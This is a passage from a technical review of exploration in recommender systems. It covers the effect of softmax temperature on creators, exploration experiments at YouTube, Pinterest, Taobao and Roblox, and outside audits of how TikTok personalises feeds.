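With a fixed set of videos, lowering α usually spreads exposure more evenly. Once creators respond, a lower α can also make the videos more alike. In the first example, every video gets 10% of the exposure at both α = 1 and α = 10, but all ten videos are the same mix at α = 1, while there are two distinct kinds at α = 10. Detecting this difference requires measuring the share of the most common kind of video as well as the share of the top video.

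*User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result without assuming that creators plan ahead. In its model, users' tastes move towards videos they like and away from those they dislike. Creators move towards the users who like their work and away from those who don't. When α is low, every creator reaches nearly the same audience, so they all move in nearly the same direction.

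If every creator always has some minimum chance of reaching every user, and nobody changes too fast, everyone provably ends up in one group or two opposite ones eventually. Softmax meets the first condition at any finite α, and so does a greedy feed with a few random recommendations added. With softmax, the grouping may take extremely long when α is high.

Limiting each user to the *k* best-matching creators can prevent this. In a simulation with 50 creators and 100 users, they measured how close the creators came to lying along a single line, where 1 means completely:

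| Creators available to each user | α = 1 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Fifty creators placed at random would score about 0.27, so with *k* = 1 the creators kept almost all of their original variety. But whenever *k* was 10 or less, each user ended up seeing only near-identical videos.

*Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025) looks at how a platform estimates users' tastes from limited data. It finds that when creators compete, the estimates should usually follow each user's data more closely than they would without competition. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026) models creators for whom higher quality takes more effort. Its selection rules range from always showing the best video to picking at random among all but the worst, which still gives creators a reason not to come last.

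The limit on *k* mattered much more than α in Lin and colleagues' simulation, and Acharya and colleagues found something similar. When only the 20 best matches for each user were eligible, creators specialised even at α = 0.01, which made the choice among those 20 almost random. A creator then has to be among a user's best matches to be shown, which rewards knowing a niche. So a platform could probably spread exposure within a short list of good matches without pushing creators towards the average, provided it doesn't score new videos too low to make the list.

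## Exploration experiments on deployed platforms

By 2018, YouTube was running a recommender that drew videos at random from a short list of good matches. This is the clearest published case of softmax selection on a large platform. Most other platforms that have published results explore by reserving places in the feed or by using estimates of uncertainty, so their experiments on exploration give only indirect evidence about the inverse temperature, α.

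### YouTube's softmax recommender

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that represents the user and each of several million videos as lists of numbers. It scores the videos as Curmei and colleagues' simulated recommender does, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule. The model divides the scores by a temperature, *T*, which is normally 1, so α is also 1. At that temperature, how random the choice is depends on the scale of the scores, which training can change.

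Applying softmax to millions of videos for every request would take too long, so the system finds a shortlist of top-scoring videos, much longer than the *K* it needs, and applies softmax only to those. In practice, it fills some of the *K* places with the highest-scoring videos and draws the others at random from the rest of the shortlist. The team ruled out epsilon-greedy selection, which could pick any video on YouTube, because it would probably lead to inappropriate recommendations.

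The *K* videos then joined those from many other sources, and a separate ranking model ordered them all. A video picked by chance therefore still had to rank well to be seen.

YouTube first tested random draws without changing how the model learned. A small share of users got randomly drawn videos, while the others got the top *K* videos from the same model. The team varied the temperature but reported a result only for α = 1, where watch time did not change significantly. Of the platform experiments described here, this is the closest to a direct test of α.

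A follow-up test let the model learn from responses to the random draws. It split users into groups of 90%, 5% and 5%. The large group and one small group got the top *K* videos from a model trained on those two groups' responses. The other small group got random draws from a model trained on that group's responses and the large group's. Both models had the same amount of training data, but only the second model's data included responses to random draws.

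Watch time was 0.07% higher in the group with random draws, or about 2.5 seconds a day for someone who watches an hour a day. Only one in 19 of the users whose data trained the model had received random draws, so the effect might be larger if more users had received them, as Chen and colleagues expected. YouTube had by then extended random draws to everyone.

### Learning from a biased log

Some changes to the training had larger effects than the random draws. Training makes the model more likely to choose a video if showing it led to watch time. Without a correction, this favours videos that the old system showed often. In one of the paper's simulations, ten items are worth from 1 to 10 points, and the old system shows the worst item most and the best item least. A new model trained on the old system's log without the correction chooses the best item only 4.5% of the time, and each of the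 two middle items 13.6% of the time.

The correction weights each logged response by the new model's probability of choosing the video, divided by the old system's probability. This gives more weight to responses to rarely shown videos, and the model in the simulation learns to choose the best item every time. On YouTube, the correction nearly tripled the share of recommendations from outside the most-recommended videos. Watch time didn't change significantly, but users watched 0.53% more videos. The correction seems to have weakened popularity feedback without changing α.

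Another change dealt with the fact that YouTube shows a page of videos. Standard training pushes nearly all the probability onto one video, which is no help in filling the other places. The new version multiplies each update by

$$K(1-p)^{K-1}$$

where *p* is the video's current chance in a single draw. With *K* = 16, the multiplier is almost 16 for a video with hardly any chance, 3.3 at a chance of 10%, 0.6 at 20% and 0.0005 at 50%. Once a video is likely to make the page, training almost stops pushing it up, and others can gain. This raised watch time by 0.85%, twelve times the gain from the random draws. Training can evidently make a softmax rule much less concentrated with no change in α.

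Each test started from the system that the previous one had improved, so the gains can't simply be added. They also depend on implementation details. The weights in the correction become very large for videos that the old system almost never showed, so YouTube capped them at about 20. Raising the cap to about 148 reduced watch time by 0.52%. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that small implementation choices can decide whether methods of this family converge.

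We can't tell from the paper whether YouTube still draws candidates this way, but researchers continue to use the training method. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on it and extends the correction over several recommendations in a row. Google researchers, including Chen, later published experiments on a very large, unnamed short-video platform whose normal system had no explicit exploration.

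### Why an ordinary A/B test misses the benefit

An A/B test divides users at random into two groups, makes a change for one group and compares the results. When the change is to add exploration, only the exploring group sees the weak videos being tried. But when a trial finds a good video, the video's score rises for everyone, so the comparison group sees it too. The difference between the groups therefore includes the harm from showing weak videos but misses much of the benefit of finding good ones.

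In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe two ways the benefit of exploration leaks to the control group. Both groups choose from the same catalogue, and both groups' models learn from the same data. The exploring group is also usually too small, at 1% to 5% of traffic, to change the catalogue or the data much. YouTube's follow-up test stopped the leak through data by training a separate model on each group's data, but both groups still shared one catalogue.

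### Splitting the videos as well as the users

Su and colleagues prevent the two groups from affecting each other through a shared catalogue by dividing the videos between them as well as the users, usually keeping each creator's videos together. Users see only their own group's videos. Each group must have the same share of the videos as of the users. If 5% of users explored the whole catalogue, each new video would get a twentieth of the trial showings it would get at full scale, and very few would take off.

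In their main experiment, one group had the platform's normal system. The other had the same system with some places reserved for new and little-seen videos, chosen for their similarity to what the user had watched before. A video lost access to the reserved places once it had enough positive responses. The researchers then counted the videos that went on to succeed without help:

| Positive responses after support ended | Period | Change in number of videos |
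|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +59% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +54% |

Exploration increased the number of big hits by about 50%. Many future hits were apparently already in the catalogue but scored too low to be shown, like the new video in the opening example.

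This is strong evidence that exploration affects which videos go viral, but it doesn't measure the top video's share. People have limited time, so much of the attention the extra hits received probably came from other videos, perhaps older ones. The biggest hit could have grown or shrunk while the number of hits rose.

The gap between the groups also widened over time, because creators in the exploring group started making more videos that caught on. That fits the models in which exposure motivates creators, though Su and colleagues don't say how much of the gain came from this effect.

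### From more hits to happier users

Su and colleagues tested whether users benefit from a larger choice of discoverable videos by hiding a random part of the catalogue from each user in one group for four weeks. The hidden part differed between users, so no video disappeared from the platform, and the ranking model still had as many candidates as before. The number of satisfied daily users fell, with satisfaction estimated by a model that predicts survey answers. The loss grew over the four weeks and was roughly proportional to the reduction in discoverable videos.

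Su and colleagues infer that adding discoverable videos would satisfy more users. This seems plausible, but the experiment only tested removing videos. Random removal takes away some of a user's established favourites, whereas exploration adds videos that the normal system had passed over. Removing a tenth of the catalogue might therefore reduce satisfaction more than adding a tenth would raise it. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit might also level off as the catalogue grows.

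A separate experiment trained two models, each on logs from a different group of users. One group had used the normal system and the other a system with Thompson sampling. Both models then served users without any exploration, so any difference in results had to come from what the models had learned. The model trained on exploratory data led to higher satisfaction, and its advantage kept growing for three months, so a test lasting a week or two would have missed much of it.

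They also developed a version of Thompson sampling for the ranking stage that needs less computation. It uses the last layer of the ranking network to estimate how uncertain each prediction is, then ranks videos by random draws around the predictions. The uncertainty was greater for newer and less popular videos, so the method, like Boltzmann-Gumbel exploration, adds more noise where there is less evidence.

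In an ordinary six-week A/B test, the method increased positive responses to videos less than a day old by 1.4% and the number of topics users responded to by 1.25%. When the researchers also split the catalogue, 5.3% more videos passed 100 positive responses within a week and 5.7% more passed 1,000. These gains are much smaller than those from reserved places, but the two systems may have given new videos very different amounts of exposure, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better.

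*Epinet for Content Cold Start* (Jeon, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Meta used Thompson sampling on Facebook Reels to select candidates from videos that fewer than 10,000 users had seen. A small added network supplied the random draws, so Meta didn't have to train many copies of the main model. Compared with a system that kept a single estimate for each prediction, this method brought these videos more traffic and higher rates of likes and completed views.

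### What the split costs

Splitting the catalogue leaves each user with fewer videos to choose from, and this does harm of its own. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured the harm at Snap by running an experiment with no treatment. Every group had an identical recommender. Two groups each contained 10% of viewers, but one could see new and little-seen posts from 70% of creators and the other from only 10%. A smaller group paired 2% of viewers with 2% of creators. Engagement with these posts fell as follows, compared with the group that had 70% of creators:

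| Measure | 10% of creators | 2% of creators |
|---|---|---|
| Story views | −1.2% | −7.6% |
| View time | −12.3% | −29.8% |
| Views of 10 seconds or more | −16.7% | −38.5% |
| Completed stories | −19.0% | −41.8% |

The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large, and engagement with established posts rose slightly. However, exploration experiments are designed to study new posts.

The losses are much smaller than the cuts to the catalogue because a feed shows each viewer only the best matches, and a smaller catalogue still contains some good ones. Shen and colleagues model the loss as

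$$\text{loss}=1-p^{1/a}$$

where *p* is the share of the catalogue that remains and *a* describes how quickly excellent matches become rare. (They write α for *a*, but it has nothing to do with the inverse temperature.) For view time, *a* is about 15, so halving the catalogue costs 4.5% however large the platform is.

If excellent matches are rarer than this formula assumes, the loss shrinks as the platform grows, but slowly. In one alternative version, halving the catalogue causes a loss of 7.1% with 10,000 candidates and 4.8% with a million. The experiment isn't enough to determine which of these possibilities is right. The formula also predicted a 21% loss of view time for the smallest group, but the actual loss was 30%.

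In an experiment with a real treatment, both groups would have equally reduced catalogues, so most of the loss would cancel out of the comparison. But the result would still come from users with less choice than usual. An extra good video might matter more to them, so the split could exaggerate the value of exploration. Keeping the loss of view time below 5% would require 47% of users and creators in each group, which leaves room for only one experiment at a time. The same limit for completed stories would require about 62% in each group, which is impossible with two groups.

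The same study contains rare evidence on how creators react to exposure. Over a couple of months, creators whose posts could reach fewer viewers posted only slightly less. Those limited to 10% of viewers got 32% less view time on new posts and submitted 2.4% fewer posts than those who could reach 70%. For those limited to 2%, the figures were 46% and 3.6%.

### Pinterest's repairs to low scores

Pinterest considered splitting its catalogue and decided against it. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the site has three main feeds and search pages, which draw on several catalogues, so a consistent split would be very expensive. A small split also can't show how users would behave with the full catalogue, and it limits how many experiments can run at once.

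They instead run ordinary A/B tests and measure how many positive responses go to under-explored pins. (Pins are the images, videos and products that Pinterest recommends.) A pin counts as under-explored until it has collected enough responses or been shown enough times that a high response rate is unlikely. Some of the benefit can still leak to the comparison group, which would make the measured gain too small, but the researchers consider this leak minor.

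PinEqualizer changes every stage of the recommender. Pinterest can't try out every new upload, so it first selects the most promising. A model predicts each pin's response rate, *r*, from its content and from information outside the platform, and the system combines this with the responses so far:

$$\frac{rN+e}{N+n}$$

Here *e* is the number of positive responses, *n* is the number of showings, and *N* sets how much the prediction counts. With a predicted rate of 5% and *N* = 100, the estimated rate for a pin that gets 15 positive responses from its first 100 showings rises to 10%.

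Much of the remaining work corrects models that score new pins too low. Pinterest's ranking models relied heavily on past response counts, which a new pin doesn't have. The system now randomly hides these counts during training, so the model depends more on the content. It also fills in missing descriptions of a pin with typical values, because a default of zero could lower the pin's score.

Only after this does the system add a bonus for uncertainty. The simple version is

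$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+b\times\text{impressions}}}$$

where *c* sets the size of the bonus and *b* how fast it shrinks. At *b* = 0.01, the bonus halves after 300 impressions. This is an upper confidence bound rule, so it involves no random draw. A more elaborate version estimates uncertainty from the last layer of the ranking network, much as Su and colleagues do.

On the pages that show related pins, the main changes had these effects:

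| Change | Responses to all new pins | Responses to under-explored pins |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved pool of promising new pins | +7.8% | +16.9% |
| Better inputs to the ranking model | +5.6% | +18.5% |
| Simple uncertainty bonus | +3.0% | +3.1% |
| Network-based bonus, compared with the simple one | +5.8% | +5.3% |

The two bonuses account for about an eighth of the summed gains for under-explored pins across all the changes Gudmundsson and colleagues list. The order of the changes may have affected these figures, since a ranking bonus can't help a pin that never reaches that stage. Still, on Pinterest, better scores and a guaranteed way into the pool did more for these pins than explicit exploration.

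In long-running comparisons with users who didn't get the changes, under-explored pins received 37% more responses on the home feed, 27% more on related pins and 13% more in search. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of new pins that collected enough responses within 28 days rose by 41%, and the number of content providers above a set share of engagement almost doubled. The last figure suggests that exposure became less concentrated, although it doesn't measure what happened to the top pin.

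Pinterest also measures the value of new pins by withholding them from some users and hiding an equal number of random pins from others. In 2025, access to new pins increased successful shopping sessions by 18.5% and other sessions in North America by roughly 3.5%. The reported 24% improvement over 2024 in North American sessions means that this benefit grew from about 2.8% to 3.5%. Part of that growth could come from better pins in 2025, because the test measures the value of new pins however users found them.

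### Why boosting unfamiliar content failed on Taobao

The short-video feed on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, kept showing people the same few subjects. Only 6.2% of what they saw came from categories they hadn't seen recently. Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *From Waste to Discovery*, tried to fix this by adding randomly chosen videos from unfamiliar categories to the pool of candidates. The number of newly discovered categories rose by 0.12% and total views fell by 0.17%, but neither change was statistically significant.

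They blame the ranking model's predictions. When a user has no history with a category, the model bases its predictions on the category's usual audience, which overestimates the interest of someone who has never chosen to watch it. Its predictions for unfamiliar videos are also so similar that they don't show which ones this user would enjoy. The added videos are therefore close to a random selection, and some of them displace better ones.

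Taobao's logs support this explanation. The model overpredicted clicks by 4% on familiar categories and by 15% on unfamiliar ones. With boosting, the excess rose to 24%, but part of that increase occurred because boosting multiplies the scores.

Pinterest found the opposite error, scoring new pins too low. Both findings can hold because a new pin has no record with any user, while a video unfamiliar to one Taobao user may have a long record with others. Selection also affects the Taobao result, because the system can compare predicted clicks with actual ones only for videos it has shown. It tends to show videos it has overrated, so the comparison leaves out most of those it underrates.

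After each request, Taobao's system saves the 200 highest-scoring videos that the user didn't see. It collects these over 30 days, keeps those from categories the user hasn't seen for 15 days, and adds up to 1,000 of them to the candidate pool for a later request. The normal ranking model then selects which videos to show.

This raised the number of newly discovered categories by 3.47% and completed views by 2.62%, both statistically significant. The 0.36% rise in total views was not significant. Of the recycled videos users saw, 86% came from unfamiliar categories, and people watched them about as readily as the platform's average video. When the system saved videos for only one day, the gain in newly discovered categories fell to a statistically insignificant 0.55%, because too few suitable videos had accumulated.

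Although Taobao's system doesn't use softmax, the result is somewhat relevant to α. The random additions resemble the random picks of epsilon-greedy selection, while the recycled videos resemble the runners-up that softmax favours at a fairly high α. On Taobao, only the recycled videos helped. However, runners-up already have good scores, so recycling them doesn't help an underrated video that never scores well.

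The evidence against random additions is also limited, because Fan and colleagues used ordinary A/B tests that ran for just over a week. If the model learned something useful from the random videos, the benefit might have reached both groups or appeared only after the tests ended. The tests show that boosting brought no quick gain, but they couldn't have detected most of the long-term gains that Su and colleagues found.

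### Fixing a new item's chance of being shown

Reserved places and bonuses give a platform only rough control over how much exposure a new item gets. In *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Zhao and two colleagues at Roblox (2025) set the chance that a new item is shown directly. They worked on thumbnails, the pictures that advertise games on the platform. Each game may have several, and Thompson sampling chooses which one a user sees.

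Systems commonly start by treating every possible success rate for a new item as equally likely. If the best existing thumbnail succeeds 5% of the time, the rate drawn for a new one will be higher about 95% of the time, and the system will show the new one. Responses on Roblox take three to seven hours to reach the system, so a bad new thumbnail could get nearly all of a game's exposure until then.

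Their method chooses the starting estimate so that the new thumbnail beats the current best with a set probability, such as 10%. If the best has a 5% success rate over 100,000 showings, the new one starts at about 4.7%, and the system gives that estimate as much weight as if it came from 10,000 showings. The system then uses ordinary Thompson sampling as responses arrive. With more than two thumbnails, the new one's share of showings could be below 10%, because it has to beat all the others.

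Roblox tried probabilities of 3% and 10% in a 20-day experiment that assigned games rather than users to groups. The rate at which people opened a game and kept playing rose by 0.20% and 0.19%, respectively. The share of showings that went to thumbnails other than the eventual winner fell from 64.1% to 52.1% with the 3% probability and to 50.6% with the 10% probability.

We can't credit all of this improvement to the new starting estimate. In the comparison group, adding a thumbnail erased the records of all the existing ones, so the system had to learn about them again. Keeping those records alone might have achieved much of it.

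New thumbnails won about 72% of the time whether their initial chance was 3% or 10%. This suggests that new thumbnails on Roblox are often better than the old ones. Roblox chose 10% partly because the system settled on a winner faster, and partly because game developers could hardly see a 3% share on their dashboards and felt that their new thumbnails weren't getting a fair trial.

Exploration can also be set separately for each item, whereas a single α applies the same rule to all of them. Gudmundsson and colleagues mention an earlier system that decides whether a new item should get more traffic, and from which group of users. This puts exposure where it may be useful.

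### Temperature in recommenders that write item codes

Some newer recommenders work more like language models. They give each item a short code and recommend an item by generating its code one part at a time. The first part might stand for a broad subject, and later parts narrow the choice to one item. At each step, the model applies softmax to the possible next parts, so temperature acts on parts of a code rather than on whole items.

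This changes what α does. Suppose a model gives football a 60% chance as the first part of the code and cookery 40%, and there are ten equally likely football videos but only one cookery video. At α = 1, the cookery video has a 40% chance and each football video has 6%. Applying softmax with α = 2 to whole items, using the logarithms of these chances as scores, would raise the cookery video's chance to 82%. Applying α = 2 to each part of the code instead lowers it from 40% to 31%, because football is the more likely first part and gains in that step.

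With greedy selection, the model would always choose football and never reach the cookery video, even though that video is the most likely item. Beam search avoids this by keeping several of the most likely partial codes at each step. If it keeps two, football and cookery both remain after the first step, and the cookery video ranks first when the search compares complete codes.

Beam search also produces a list of different items, whereas repeated random draws may return the same one twice. This makes beam search attractive when the goal is to return the most likely items. However, it has no randomness, and a list of very likely codes can be full of similar items. Kool and colleagues combined beam search with random sampling by using the Gumbel trick within the search.

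*DPE-Rec* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested where randomness is useful in a model that completes playlists and outfits. Each item has a four-part code. During one stage of training, the model produces several random suggestions for each unfinished playlist or outfit and learns from those that match the missing items. The researchers varied the temperature for one part of the code at a time.

For the first part, accuracy peaked at a temperature of 0.6, or an α of about 1.7. For each of the other three parts, it was highest at 0.2, or an α of 5, and fell as the temperature rose. Since 0.2 was the lowest temperature tested, an even higher α might have worked better for those three. A random choice in the first part leads the model to try another broad kind of item, but in later parts it is more likely to spoil a good match.

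The order in which the model fills in the parts of a code also affects its suggestions. This model can start with any part, and it normally starts with those it predicts with the most confidence, which tend to be the later ones. These rule out most of the alternatives for the first part, so the suggestions become too similar. Filling in the first part first, without changing the temperature, improved accuracy on playlists of all three lengths tested.

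The whole training stage, including the random suggestions, improved the main accuracy measure by 29% on average, but Ma and colleagues don't report how much of this came from the choice of temperatures. The temperatures applied only during training, on stored playlists and outfits. The finished model fills in the parts where its confidence is highest, so a platform can't use the best values found here to decide how random its live recommendations should be.

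## Measuring exploration on TikTok from outside

Platforms can study exploration by changing their own recommenders, but researchers outside TikTok see only which videos its main feed, For You, shows people. They collect viewing histories from real users or run automated accounts, and measure how closely the feed follows each user's past activity. This gives only indirect evidence of how the recommender chooses videos.

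### Sorting videos into "exploit" and "explore"

*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) used viewing histories donated by 347 people, covering 9.2 million views of 4.9 million videos. Its main analysis uses the first 1,000 videos from each of the 220 histories that were long enough.

They label a video "exploit" if it has a visible link to the user's past, which means it either comes from the same creator as one of the previous 50 videos or shares a hashtag with certain earlier videos. These are any of the previous 50 that the user liked or watched to the end, any earlier video the user saved as a favourite, and any earlier video by a creator the user follows. They label everything else "explore".

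Suppose someone likes a video tagged #sourdough. Another #sourdough video counts as "exploit" if it appears 30 places later, but as "explore" if it appears 60 places later and has no other link.

Some links arise by chance, so Vombatkere and colleagues shuffled the videos among users and applied the same rule. The rule labelled 20% of the shuffled videos "exploit", compared with a little over 50% of the real ones. They conclude that TikTok exploits known interests in 30% to 50% of a user's first thousand videos.

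The lower figure comes from subtracting the full 20 points, which is probably too much, since chance links matter only for videos that TikTok didn't personalise. If a share *e* of the feed is personalised and the rule catches all of it, then

$$e+0.2\,(1-e)=0.5$$

which gives *e* = 37.5%. The true share could be higher, because the rule will miss some personalised videos.

The rule may also count links that have nothing to do with the user's behaviour. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *SILC*, found that TikTok's web app receives a list of about 30 videos at a time. If the donors' feeds worked the same way, a video three places after a liked one was often already on the list when the user pressed like. The like can't have caused that recommendation, but the rule would still count the link.

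Vombatkere and colleagues also ran five bots for 1,000 videos each. One skipped everything. The others watched all or half of the videos, and two of these also liked and followed at random. On average, 31% of the bots' videos counted as "exploit". This is consistent with the feed having less to learn from random behaviour, but most of the links that the rule can detect depend on likes, follows and completed views. For the bot that skipped everything, a video could count as "exploit" only if its creator had appeared recently.

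The same problem affects the finding about which actions matter most. The researchers compared the quarter of users with the most "exploit" videos (74% on average) and the quarter with the fewest (31%):

| Behaviour | Fewest "exploit" videos | Most "exploit" videos |
|---|---|---|
| Videos liked | 3% | 14% |
| Videos from followed creators | 2% | 30% |
| Average share of each video watched | 84% | 93% |
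| Videos skipped within a second | 9% | 11% |

They conclude that following and liking drive personalisation most. But the rule is more likely to find a link when someone likes more videos, even if TikTok ignores the likes. People may also like more videos because their feed already suits them.

### Repeating the audits in 2025

The ranking of actions matched that of an earlier bot study, *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022), which found that following had the strongest influence, ahead of liking and watching for longer. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated parts of both studies in January and February 2025. They ran pairs of accounts in which one only watched videos and the other also liked some, followed creators or watched certain videos for longer.

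The share of videos that matched the bots' assigned interests seemed to reproduce, at about 36% compared with an earlier range of 30% to 50%. However, a video counted as a match if any of its hashtags contained a word from a fixed list, which included "cat", "fun" and "love". Read literally, that rule counts #education as a match for "cat". The figure also isn't corrected for chance matches, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

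The earlier ranking of actions did not reproduce. Watching for longer now had the strongest effect and following accounts the second strongest, while liking helped only when the bots liked videos on particular subjects. Watching a video four times had a strong effect, whereas the earlier work had found little gain from watching more than 75% of a video. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were also less similar than before, with a hashtag similarity of 10% instead of 35%.

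Mosnar and colleagues found a possible sign that TikTok explores first and exploits later. When bots liked videos on their assigned subjects, the share of such videos fell at first. After about 1,000 videos it rose sharply and overtook the share for bots that watched for longer.

There are two reasons to doubt this result. First, the recommender may never have received the likes. When the researchers requested the accounts' data from TikTok, the likes and follows were missing for most of them, and the same was true of ordinary accounts that used only the website. Second, the design gave each account four sessions of 250 videos, so a rise after 1,000 videos would begin where one account's planned history ends, unless the count combines several accounts. The donated histories can't settle the question because their analysis also stops at 1,000 videos. In them, the "exploit" share was roughly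 steady after the first 100.

Audit findings go out of date quickly because the content, the platform and the recommender all keep changing. By 2025, about a quarter of the items in the bots' feeds were advertisements and one in 20 was a livestream. TikTok banned five bots during the study and 15 afterwards. Some of the code from the earlier studies was missing or incomplete, so Mosnar and colleagues had to rebuild much of the method. When a repeated audit gives a different result, it's hard to know whether TikTok's algorithm changed or only the audit method did.

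Even within one dataset, results can depend heavily on how similarity is measured. Under a strict measure of hashtag similarity, feeds in different countries were about a tenth as similar as feeds within the United States, while under a looser measure, similarity was about 65% between countries and 80–90% within the United States.

### Newer audits with language models

More recent audits use a language model to judge whether each video fits a bot's interests. This avoids some of the problems with hashtags, which many videos lack.

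Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, used bots to simulate users interested in gaming, food or both. TikTok usually began showing many more matching videos within the first 200 videos. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, studied the mobile app, which most users prefer to the website. Their bots watched cooking, fitness or sports betting videos and skipped the rest. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, followed bots for up to 15 days as they simulated users interested in politics, vaccines, climate change or the flat-earth theory. Most of these bots also watched cooking videos.

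| Audit | How accounts showed interest | Matching share of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Vombatkere and colleagues | Real users' normal behaviour | 30–50% |
| Mosnar and colleagues | Watched for longer or liked | 36% |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Searched for the subject, then watched | 38–45% |
| Baumann and colleagues | Rewatched, liked and followed | 52–67% |
| Pecher and colleagues | Watched, liked and saved | Up to about 70–80% |

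These figures don't show that TikTok explored less over time. The bots with the highest shares also gave the strongest signals, and some had broader interests than others. New accounts may get more exploration than established ones, as Pecher and colleagues acknowledge.

Pecher and colleagues' bots that simulated an interest in US politics had two periods, near the end of the third and sixth days, when only about 20% of videos matched that interest. The researchers call these exploration phases. That may be right, but a temporary change in the available videos or in TikTok's rules for political content could also have caused the drops.

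The results for climate change show that a low share can be misleading. Eight bots began by watching climate videos, but their feeds contained only six more over the whole period, while the feeds of the eight politics bots contained 5,117 political videos. Pecher and colleagues suspect that TikTok suppresses some subjects. If climate change is one of them, the climate bots saw unrelated videos because of a content rule, whether or not TikTok was exploring their interests.

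### Why a feed doesn't reveal α

A video with no visible link to a user's past may still have the highest score. Suppose someone has liked only football videos, but people with similar histories also enjoy gardening. The recommender might then score some gardening videos above every football video. Greedy selection would show them, and an auditor would label them "explore".

An outside observer can also mistake exploration for exploitation. If football videos make up 60% of a shortlist and the recommender picks from it at random (α = 0), about 60% of the feed will look like exploitation. A greedy recommender (infinite α) would produce the same figure if 60% of its top-scoring videos were about football.

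Better labels would not solve the problem. Even if an auditor knew exactly how often the feed chose each video, different scores and values of α could produce the same result:

| Video | Score in system A (α = 10) | Score in system B (α = 20) | Chance of selection in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.30 | 0.25 | 66.5% |
| Cookery | 0.20 | 0.20 | 24.5% |
| Gardening | 0.10 | 0.15 | 9.0% |

The gaps between scores are half as large in system B, but α is twice as high. Softmax odds depend only on the product of α and the score gap, so an observer without information about the scores could not tell the systems apart, no matter how many observations they made.

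An auditor could in principle estimate that product. Kaplan and colleagues found a way to copy one account's viewing history to other accounts, which then received similarly personalised feeds. With enough copies, an auditor could count how often each video appears and calculate the odds of seeing one video rather than another. TikTok would have to be choosing from the same candidate videos for every copy at the same moment, and even then, differences between the feeds could come from a random shortlist or from TikTok's own experiments. Kaplan and colleagues used the copies to test whether users can get rid of unwanted subjects, and their results don't include this estimate.

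There may also be no α to find, since TikTok's public description of its feed doesn't mention a softmax draw.

### How concentrated views are

The most detailed figures on concentration come from Kuaishou, a large Chinese short-video app. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Shorter Is Different*, counted first-week views for 248 million videos uploaded over about two weeks in the summer of 2024. They compared these with 4.7 million videos on Bilibili, a Chinese site for longer videos:

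| Measure | Kuaishou | Bilibili |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.01% of videos' share of views | 22.7% | 6.8% |
| Top 0.1% of videos' share of views | 58.8% | 28.9% |
| Bottom 80% of videos' share of views | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.977 | 0.959 |

The Gini coefficients are close, although the share of the top 0.1% is twice as large on Kuaishou. Even there, no single video comes close to dominating, unlike in the simulated feed, where one item took almost every like. The top 0.01% contains about 25,000 videos, and each gets on average about one in every 110,000 views.

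A few videos can get most of the attention without always coming from the same creators. Creators whose videos usually rank in the lower half were more likely to have a hit (a video in the top 5%) on Kuaishou than on Bilibili.

Estimates of how concentrated views are on TikTok depend heavily on the sample. *#TulsaFlop* (2020), a case study of videos about a Trump rally, found that the top 1% of videos in its dataset had 76% of plays. In more recent data that Masood and colleagues collected from 100 users, the top 20% of videos had about 80%. The curve they fit to the data implies only 54%, so one of these figures may be wrong. Their sample includes only videos that TikTok showed to at least one of the 100 users, which probably makes views look less concentrated than they are.

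*Just Another Hour on TikTok* (Steel, Ruths and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to a complete sample by collecting nearly all the posts still available from one hour in April 2024. The 5.2 million posts averaged 2,533 views, but the most common view count was about 100. The paper doesn't report the share of views that went to the top posts. The collection tool also affects the sample. *WhichTok?* (2026) found that one commercial tool returned videos with higher view counts than TikTok's own research service did.

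None of these studies links concentration to a change in exploration. Kuaishou and Bilibili differ in video length, subject matter and how people choose what to watch, so the comparison can't isolate the recommender's role. Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, found that inequality in engagement stayed fairly stable over time on X, YouTube and Gab, but they didn't measure exploration either.

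The closest evidence comes from Baumann and colleagues, who found that the videos in a bot's feed tended to have fewer likes when more of the feed matched the bot's interests. This suggests that exploiting personal tastes may spread attention away from the biggest hits, as expected if users' tastes differ. But TikTok may show new accounts popular videos first and less popular ones later, whatever the accounts do. In Mosnar and colleagues' study, the average popularity of videos fell by about 65% between the first and last 125 videos in some groups of accounts, and by about as much for comparison accounts that showed no special interest.

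A stronger test would compare nearly complete samples of TikTok posts from before and after a known change in exploration. TikTok would have to disclose the change, and collecting the samples would be slow. Steel and colleagues needed five months to collect posts from one full hour and from one minute of each hour of a day.
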